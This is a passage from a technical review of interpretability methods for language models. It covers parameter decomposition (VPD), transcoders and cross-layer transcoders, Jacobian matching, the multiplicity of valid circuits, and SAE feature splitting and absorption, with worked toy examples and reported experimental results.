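The model does better with random amounts of the unimportant parts than with none, possibly because these parts still help slightly. Another possible reason is that the researchers trained on random and adversarial masks and deliberately left out masks that keep only the important parts. They report that a decomposition trained on the omitted masks easily gets almost perfect scores, which wouldn't show that it had captured more of the model's computation. The same problem could affect any method that judges a small set of parts only by whether it gives the right output.

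The importance function is a weak point. In the 2026 paper, it is an eight-layer transformer that reads the text in both directions. By the dimensions given there, it has about 540 million weights, some 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. It isn't part of the final explanation, and the masks test its predictions, but a researcher who wants to know which parts matter on a new input has to rely on a network that nobody has explained.

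### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs trained on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. Because a rank-one piece of one matrix is hard to compare directly with a feature that writes to several layers, they counted active parts per module, per reconstructed MLP output, and by total active parameters. By all three counts, VPD raised the cross-entropy less for a given number of active parts.

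That comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. This requires a decision about what each transcoder receives as input. It can be the activations of the original model, or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. They trained separate transcoders for each case and tested them in both:

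| Method | Rise in cross-entropy, original activations | Rise in cross-entropy, activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests | 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests |

VPD's clear advantage disappears here. With 16 features active per layer, transcoders trained and tested on original activations raised the cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did far worse when test conditions differed from training conditions, and CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with errors present learns to compensate for them, which the original MLP doesn't need to do. VPD's masked network keeps the original architecture and contains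 only pieces of the original weights, so it has less room for such corrections.

The stability is some evidence that VPD's parts correspond to what the model does, but it could also come from how VPD was trained. VPD was trained on a wide variety of masks, which resemble both tests, whereas each transcoder was trained under only one condition. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the two conditions might also be more stable.

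The researchers then tested whether the parts are understandable. They gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they counted only importances above 0.1, VPD's parts scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final output. VPD's stability therefore doesn't seem to make its parts harder to understand.

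### Attention, and parts that matter on nearly every token

Weight matrices in attention layers split in the same way as those in MLPs, so VPD can help to show why a model attends to one token and not another, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from a query matrix and a key matrix. If both are sums of rank-one parts, the score between the activation vectors x and y at two positions is also a sum:

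$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c\cdot x)\,(U_c \cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'}\cdot y)$$

Here c runs over the query parts and c′ over the key parts. The formula leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the positions. Each term shows how much one pair of parts contributes, and the middle factor is the same on every input.

In the second layer, one such pair directs attention to the most recent tokens. Both parts have weights in several heads, so the behaviour is spread across them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query parts one at a time, only removing this pair's query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

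A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post about VPD suspected that the method can find only parts that affect a small share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the two parts behind this behaviour are important on 97 and almost 100 per cent of tokens. But they admit that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the network used all of them on every token. VPD tells parts apart by the inputs on which each can be removed, so it has little information for separating parts that are needed on every input.

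A part in a single matrix is usually just one step of a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose grouping parts that tend to be important together. In their scheme, each use of a group costs

$$\log_2 k + \alpha R$$

where k is the number of groups, R is the number of rank-one parts in the group, and α is a setting that the researcher chooses. Larger groups make for fewer names to learn, but a reader then has to look at more parts each time. Take 10,000 groups and two single parts that are important equally often, and together half of those times. Merging them pays if α is below about 6.6. The scheme looks only at parts that matter at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions. The researchers seldom used the groups, because they found most of the single parts understandable.

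They also point out that VPD looks for a short description of the weights that matter on an input, whereas they want a short description of the computation. That description would also have to cover how the parts interact at each neuron's nonlinearity, and low rank and low frequency are only stand-ins for the computation's simplicity.

### Larger models and a return to activations

A model with 67 million parameters is very small by current standards, but Bushnaq and colleagues write in their post that they consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the four requirements but needs much less computation, because it looks only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs. It leaves the rest of the weights unexplained.

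Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, doubt that VPD's training signal works in deep models, since it has to travel back from the final output through every later layer. They also argue that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that activations are needed to tell which split the model uses. Their method trains a sparse encoder like that of an SAE and pairs each feature with one rank-one part. The part is switched on exactly when its feature is active. If x is the input to the matrix and z_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the reconstructed output is

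$$\hat{y} = \sum_c z_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the matrix's true output y, together with the error in reconstructing the activations from the features. A transcoder is a special case of this method. In the general method, a part can read a different direction from the one that determines whether it is on.

Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix in each of three pretrained models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. They trained every method with 32 parts active per token. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked the odd text out 62 per cent of the time for their parts, but did no better than chance for VPD's, at 20 per cent. Their parts were also much less redundant. The tokens on which two parts were active overlapped by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.44 for VPD. Adding their local loss to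 VPD improved its results, but it still did worse than their method.

Chance-level scores suggest that VPD failed to find a useful decomposition in this setting. The method may not scale well, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several of its settings usually need retuning for each new model. The results do show that a local training signal makes readable parts easier to find in larger models.

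However, Cao and colleagues dropped the losses that make the parts sum to the weights and that let unimportant parts be removed in any combination, because these losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without these losses, each part is still a rank-one matrix that a researcher can edit, but it may not be a piece of the original matrix, and one mechanism could be split across several parts that are active in different contexts. The features that switch the parts on also come from activations, so they may reflect patterns in the data that the model does not use.

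## Whether pressure for few active parts misreports the mechanism

The example with ten yes/no properties showed that a lookup table can have a lower L0 than the true description of a network, but that table wasn't trained. To find out whether training produces anything similar, researchers have trained transcoders on small networks whose mechanism they already knew. In two of these experiments, the transcoder got the network's outputs right using steps that the network doesn't take.

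### A feature for one repeated input

The note in which Olah compares sorting algorithms also contains an experiment. It starts from a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, with two ReLU neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If x_i is −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. Each number in the training data was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer, and its features were almost exactly the same as the layer's neurons.

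He then repeated one input p, which has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned a feature that adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where k and b are numbers that training sets. This feature is active on p and outputs p. The layer has no neuron for the combination and treats the three numbers separately, so the "datapoint feature", as Olah calls it, is mechanistically unfaithful. The transcoder still had a feature for each of the three numbers, but their directions had shifted so that none of them was active on p.

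A made-up and deliberately crude transcoder shows what can go wrong. Let its datapoint feature have k = 1 and b = 2, let its feature for x₁ be ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and let those for x₂ and x₃ follow the same pattern. In the first three places, it gives these outputs:

| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Active neurons in the layer | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
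| 1, 1, 1 (the point p) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The transcoder is exact on p but wrong on inputs close to it. If the three numbers rarely occur together outside p, these errors add little to the training loss.

Olah names two conditions for a transcoder to memorise a point p that the layer itself has not memorised. The point must recur in the transcoder's training data, and training must penalise active features. He varied the point's frequency and the strength of the penalty, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, memorisation was only marginal. A rough calculation also gives the product. The datapoint feature reduces the number of active features by two each time p occurs, so if p makes up a fraction r of the data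 and each active feature adds a penalty of about λ, the feature lowers the average penalty by about 2λr.

No single passage makes up 5 per cent of a language model's training text, but many passages recur word for word, and a large dictionary has room for features specific to them. Some of those features will be correct, because language models very likely memorise some texts too. It is hard to tell whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

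### Comparing responses to small changes

The transcoder's output on p is correct, so comparing outputs there can't reveal the datapoint feature. Olah proposes comparing how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that gives, for every output and every input, how fast that output changes as that input changes. For the first three places at p, the Jacobians of the layer and of the crude transcoder are

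$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each output of the layer depends only on the corresponding input, but in the transcoder one feature produces all three outputs, so each output depends on all three inputs.

Jacobian matching adds the penalty

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

to the transcoder's training loss. This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. Full Jacobians would take too much computation for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. Jacobians are also easier to compare than weights. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights changes the numbers in the layer but not what it computes, and the Jacobian stays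 the same.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly rotated. Olah sees two obstacles to using it more widely. The first is that a transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously, using features with large weights and strongly negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty, but they can change the Jacobian a great deal. The tanh penalty used for CLTs makes this harder. The second obstacle is superposition. If one feature occupies ten neurons that also help to represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. A good explanation would leave out the small ones, so it shouldn't match the Jacobian exactly. He presents all of this as preliminary and with low confidence.

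Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, made the same comparison in a real language model. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, they measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and those of an MLP layer in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The similarity appeared to get worse as the transcoders got larger. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar when they tested their CLTs with small changes. The size of the effects differed greatly from that in the original model, especially for larger dictionaries. They suspect that this is partly because their replacement model does not recalculate normalisation. Still, a larger dictionary can evidently reproduce a model's activations better while responding to changes less like the model does.

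The low L0 may itself be part of the reason. Each active feature contributes a rank-one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, so with 50 active features the output can respond to small changes along at most 50 directions. The MLP may respond along many more. Lindsey and colleagues see this as a reason why transcoders were less faithful than their own alternative, a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). They developed MOLTs because transcoders break a computation into a great many narrow pieces, which is inefficient and may not be how the model does it. A MOLT computes

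$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The factor with φ determines how active transform t is, and U_tV_t is a matrix of rank up to 512. Only a few transforms are active on any one input, but each can respond along many directions. With the same number of parameters and the same L0, MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders. At equal L0, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were.

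The comparison at equal L0 favors MOLTs, because a transform of rank 512 counts as one active part, the same as a transcoder feature that writes in a single direction. The researchers also found it harder to interpret what a transform does than to interpret when it is active. Still, the result suggests that a sparse explanation can be more faithful if its parts can be more complicated. The researchers give addition as an example of a computation split into too many pieces. Transcoders divide it into entries such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". These are accurate in a sense, but other work suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can add them, and the entries miss this arrangement.

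### Two steps turned into one

A per-layer transcoder must at least match the network's state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more ways to depart from the network's steps, because its features from early layers can supply the output of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Goldstein and colleagues, listed at ICML 2026) tests this on a hand-wired network.

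The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0, and if they differ, one of the two is 1. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

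$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. On the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, for example, e and g are 1, so i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, with about two features active per input. Only eight of the first layer's features were ever active, and none of the second layer's were. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs for which the expression is true, and write the correct values for both layers. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false and cancels that XOR's values. The CLT therefore represents i as determined directly by the inputs. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step, with a second-layer feature that depends only on e, f, g and h.

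Intervening on e shows the difference. On the input above, setting e to 0 in the real network changes i to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT, i would stay at 1, because the feature that writes i reads the original inputs. A researcher who trusted the CLT would expect e to have no effect on the answer.

The pressure for few active features can't fully explain where training ended up. Suppose the CLT can also add a fixed constant to its outputs. If its features copied the network's five neurons, each would be active on a quarter of the inputs, for an L0 of 1.25. A lookup table in the first layer needs one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active, which gives an L0 of 12/16 = 0.75. A per-layer transcoder could use the same table for the first layer but would still need a feature for i in the second, so its L0 couldn't fall below 1. Minimising L0 therefore favours the one-step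 table. But the trained CLT has about two active features, so it would be less sparse than either the table or the true description.

### The low price of writing to many layers

Lange and colleagues argue that the CLT's loss puts little penalty on such shortcuts. Approximating several layers with one usually takes many more features, but the loss penalizes active features and adds no penalty for a larger dictionary. Once a feature in the first layer is active, it can also write to later layers with little extra penalty.

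The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Concatenating N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so a feature that writes to nine layers is penalised for a length of 3. If training penalised each layer's vector separately and added the results, the total would be 9, the same as for nine features that write to one layer each. Lange and colleagues consider this the most promising change to try first, though they had not yet trained a CLT with it.

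A commenter on their write-up had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3, an open language model, and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may be why. If the added lengths stay inside it, the penalty for nine decoder vectors of length 1 works out as follows, for a strongly active feature (where c times its activity is 1) and a weakly active one (0.1):

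| Arrangement | Penalty if strongly active | Penalty if weakly active |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, vectors joined end to end | 0.995 | 0.29 |
| One feature, lengths added | 1.000 | 0.72 |
| Nine features with one vector each | 6.85 | 0.90 |

For a strongly active feature, adding the lengths hardly changes the penalty, because the tanh has levelled off. Nine separate features still incur nearly seven times the penalty. Applying the tanh to each layer's vector before adding would remove the lower penalty for combining them, but it would do so even for features that belong in many layers.

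That conflict affects any remedy. In cross-layer superposition, a single CLT feature fairly summarises what several layers do, but a feature that persists through ten layers can look just like a shortcut past nine of them. To tell them apart, Lange and colleagues suggest interrupting what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce a feature, but fail if a later step needs the earlier one's result, as it does in their toy network. They also suggest letting features write to only the next few layers, such as five. Features could then skip steps within those layers, but not across the whole network. Training would also take much less compute, because an 80-layer model would need about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of more than 3,000.

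### Signs of collapse in GPT-2 and Gemma

With only 16 possible inputs, a complete lookup table is small. Real text has far too many combinations for that, so a CLT for a language model may have to learn intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the same shortcut in two language models.

They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with about 12 to 15 active per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one loss for all layers. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

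We would expect this if the CLT moved later computation into early features, but also if the CLT were faithful. When the model keeps a feature active through many layers, a faithful CLT should show it once, in the layer where it starts, while per-layer transcoders should show it again in every layer. Counting active features therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

Attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, showed a more extreme pattern. For each prompt, the researchers calculated what share of the positive contributions to the model's top prediction came from features up to a given layer. The study's text gives 60 prompts, divided equally among memorised passages, prompts written for the purpose and random sentences from the internet, but the figure caption gives 45. The share rose roughly evenly from layer to layer with per-layer transcoders, whereas with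 the CLT nearly all the positive contributions came from features in the first two layers.

Here too, part of the difference follows from how a CLT works. An arrow from one of its features adds up what that feature writes at every later layer, so even a contribution written near the end of the model is attributed to the layer where the feature reads. Unlike the tools for GPT-2, these two also came from different developers, so differences in training may have affected the result. Still, if nearly all the influence comes from the first two layers, most of what the model does in its later layers must be either missing from the CLT's account or contained in the decoder vectors of early features.

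### The MIT licence

The MIT licence, a standard text included with much software, gives users the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" at this point with a probability of nearly 100 per cent. A model could do this by reciting memorised text, or by combining general language patterns with some memorisation. Lange and colleagues traced the prediction with both tools and got opposite answers.

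The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of late features. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they single out "sell". The first group receives input from features for the phrase "and/or" and for software licences in general. It also has direct connections from words specific to this licence, which may be the memorised part. On this account, the model predicts "sell" mostly from general knowledge of language, with a correction from memorisation.

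The CLT also had a feature that promotes "sell", and one that was active on exactly the commas in this list. But both connected mainly to features in the first two layers, and those features either identified single words or were active on everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. According to this explanation, the model matches the words of the licence and looks up the next one.

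They then checked whether the verb features respond to anything other than the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the first 20 prompts and none of the second 20. When the researchers steered the features negatively, at a strength they describe as modest, Gemma continued the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". On a licence they had made up, the same intervention shifted Gemma's predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "licensing".

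The verb features work on texts other than the MIT licence, so the researchers argue that the CLT has left out a real step. If the features were active only on the licence, a CLT could reasonably absorb them into a feature for it. The interventions make the researchers' reading the more likely one, because they change the grammar of Gemma's answer in the way the features' labels predict. But the interventions used directions from the per-layer transcoders, so they show that Gemma responds to those directions, not how much of its certainty about "sell" comes from them when nobody intervenes.

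Lange and colleagues concede that either tool could be right. Gemma may use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case some of the structure found with the per-layer transcoders is spurious. Unlike in the toy network, the true circuit is unknown. The licence is also the kind of repeated text for which Olah's model predicts spurious features, and that prediction applies to both tools.

### Intermediate steps that CLTs do find

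Ameisen and colleagues recognised this danger when they introduced the method. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then keep strengthening each other. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does not show this interaction. They write that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there.

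However, CLT graphs don't always collapse to a single step. The Dallas graph contains a step for Texas, and swapping in features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. Ameisen and colleagues also gave the 18-layer model the N and asked it to finish the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" excite features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and these excite features for writing "DAG". *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also uses CLTs to study the middle of the network.

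That study (2025) found that in models trained on several languages, all the languages converge in a shared space in the middle layers, even if most of the training text was English. A CLT that had moved everything into the first layers could hardly have shown this convergence.

These cases show that the loss doesn't force a CLT to skip every intermediate step. They can't show how often it skips one, because a step missing from the graph can't be found by looking only at the graph. The Texas step is convincing because the researchers tested it in the original model. To find a step the graph omits, researchers need to disturb the model's middle layers and check whether the output changes even though the graph shows nothing there.

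### Whether correct predictions are enough

Several commenters on the study questioned what the toy network proves. One suggested that the CLT had simply missed a feature in this particular case. Another pointed out that all the tests used inputs of 1 and −1, and that the example would be more convincing if the CLT gave wrong outputs on other numbers. Such failures are easy to construct for an ideal lookup table. Suppose it has one feature per input, each of which is active only if the numbers match its own pattern closely enough:

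$$\text{ReLU}(\pm a \pm b \pm c \pm d - 3)$$

On a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1. The table gives i = 0, because the sum is at most 2 + 1 = 3 and so no feature is active. The trained CLT has different features, and the researchers would have to run it to find where it fails.

The commenter went further and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but they hold that this is not enough. Two models could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

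Part of this disagreement disappears if predictions also cover interventions. The two multipliers give the same answers until someone removes a step, and then they fail in different ways, as the two sorting algorithms did. The explanation that fits the wrong multiplier would therefore make a wrong prediction about the altered model. This matters to someone who wants to edit the model, or to check that it calculates an answer before stating it, but not to someone who only wants to know how it will behave on new inputs.

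How researchers search for the new inputs also matters. An explanation that is right on a million test prompts may still fail on rare ones, and researchers seldom know in advance which ones. Knowing the mechanism would help them find these inputs, as it did when Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would make their bracket circuit fail.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

So far, the question has been whether an explanation matches the one mechanism a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests are strict enough to pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

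One of their networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

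Researchers can also start by proposing an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry it out. They test a match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking that both give the same output. This is stricter than comparing outputs alone because it also tests the steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

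As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. No network had just one circuit with just one interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers searched only the small final layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

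Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than an entirely different one. In the XOR network of Lange and colleagues, always choosing the explanation with the lowest L0 (the fewest active parts) would select the wrong one.

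The explanations probably disagree less than the numbers suggest. A working circuit may still work after a harmless connection is added, and the enlarged version then counts as a separate circuit. Each circuit was also tested only with everything else removed, which shows that it is sufficient, but a network with spare capacity can contain several sufficient circuits and use all of them at once. A test that removes the other parts in different combinations, like the one in parameter decomposition, would reject a circuit that leaves out parts the network also relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to justify leaving a component out, and should account for all of a network's internal states.

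The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once. The drop was significant up to four gates, with no clear further drop beyond that. A language model has to do far more with each of its neurons, so it may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

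They also consider that a single explanation may not be necessary. Physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. An explanation that lets someone predict and control a network may be good enough for that person's purpose, even if other explanations would work equally well. This is close to the view of the commenter who cared only about predictions, and it has the same limit. Two circuits that pass today's tests equally well may imply different results for an untried intervention, so a researcher planning that intervention has to find out where the circuits differ.

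## Whether pressure for few active parts distorts the parts themselves

An explanation of one input helps explain another only if some of its parts recur there with the same meaning. Researchers therefore hope that their dictionaries contain the parts the network reuses. But a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with few active features even if those features are too narrow, miss cases they should cover, or mix several properties.

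### What a larger dictionary adds

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad feature is often replaced by several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. In a 2023 example, a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Sparsity can favour narrow features, since a single "blue square" feature can replace two active ones, "blue" and "square". But a larger SAE also has room for features that a smaller one lacked. To tell these cases apart, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error should fall if the added feature brings new information, and rise if the SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction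 then contains it twice.

They did this with eight SAEs, each with between 768 and 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small. Larger SAEs had features of both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs. For the SAE that had the feature, the difference was 0.29.

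Other features in the larger SAEs each closely matched several features in a smaller one, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of the first. It was trained to represent each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of a few of its own 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others. Given only the descriptions of such parts, a language model identified the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

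Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. Small SAEs miss features, and many features in large SAEs can be divided.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so its parts leave out much of what makes each feature distinct. A network could also have a real Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with the one for scientists. The meta-SAE shows that the directions are related, but not whether later layers use "Einstein" or "scientist".

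### Absorption in numbers

Splitting requires extra features, so a small enough dictionary limits it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related fault, feature absorption, that a small dictionary doesn't prevent. In absorption, when a general feature and a specific one both apply to an input, the general feature stays inactive and the specific feature also represents what the general one would have.

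Suppose 40 per cent of inputs have a general property, such as starting with S, and 10 per cent have a specific one, such as being the word "short". Every input with the specific property also has the general one.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active features if kept apart | Active features after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 60% | none | none |
| General property only | 30% | general | general |
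| Both properties | 10% | general and specific | specific |
| Average number active | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

After absorption, the specific feature's direction includes the general one, so the reconstruction is still perfect. This reduces the number of active features by as much as merging two properties into "A only", "B only" and "both" does, but two features are enough here because the specific property never occurs without the general one.

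Chanin and colleagues prove that training favours this gap. Let f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the general and the specific property, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The encoder vectors e and decoder vectors d are

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On an input with both properties, the general feature has an activity of 1 − δ and the specific one an activity of 1. The output is

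$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is correct for every δ. On an input with only the general property, the general feature has an activity of 1 and the output is f₁, which is also correct. The reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer one δ over another. But the average total activity, which L1 penalises, is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (2-\delta) = 0.5 - 0.1\,\delta$$

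so training can always lower the loss by increasing δ. L0 stays at 0.5 until absorption is complete and then drops to 0.4.

In the proof, the specific feature's decoder vector can grow to length √2. Many SAEs fix this length at 1, so the feature must activate more strongly to compensate. The penalised total at full absorption is then 0.44, still below 0.5.

A short description doesn't require the gap. As with animal and bird, keeping the two features separate takes slightly fewer bits than absorption, even though L0 is higher.

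Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the other two. Absorption was partial if the specific feature sometimes occurred alone. In one such case, the general feature's activity fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the specific one was present.

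### A gap at the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the model's activations. They then searched for SAE features that also detected the letter.

One feature in an early layer seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

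Ablating the "short" feature changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, and the SAE represented that information as part of the feature for the word.

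They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It also occurred in SAEs that have no L1 penalty and instead keep a fixed number of features active. This makes sense, because leaving one feature inactive on "short" makes room for another that reduces the error elsewhere. Their measure counts only cases where one feature clearly takes over and the main one is completely inactive, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is.

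Absorption is hard to notice without a known answer to check against. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, those texts would all contain such words, but they wouldn't show which S words the feature misses. This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as a monitor, because a feature that seems to track deception might be inactive in some kinds of deception, and its most active examples wouldn't show that either.

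### When L0 is too low

Absorption doesn't increase the reconstruction error. If an SAE has fewer active features than are needed to represent the data, some error is unavoidable, and mixing features can reduce it. Suppose property B is present on 60 per cent of the inputs that have property A, and the SAE can activate only one feature on those inputs. With a feature for A alone, the squared error is 1 whenever B is present, or 0.6 on average. If the feature's direction is A plus 0.6 of B, the error is 0.16 when B is present and 0.36 when it is absent, or 0.24 on average. The mixed feature lowers the average error but adds some of B to inputs that don't have it.

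Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with known features. In one test, five features were each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so an average of two were active per input (a true L0 of 2). An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct features but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from them. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth, and the SAE's version of each of the four took on a share of the fifth. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the shares became negative too. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might similarly include a negative share of a Harry Potter feature if the two were negatively correlated.

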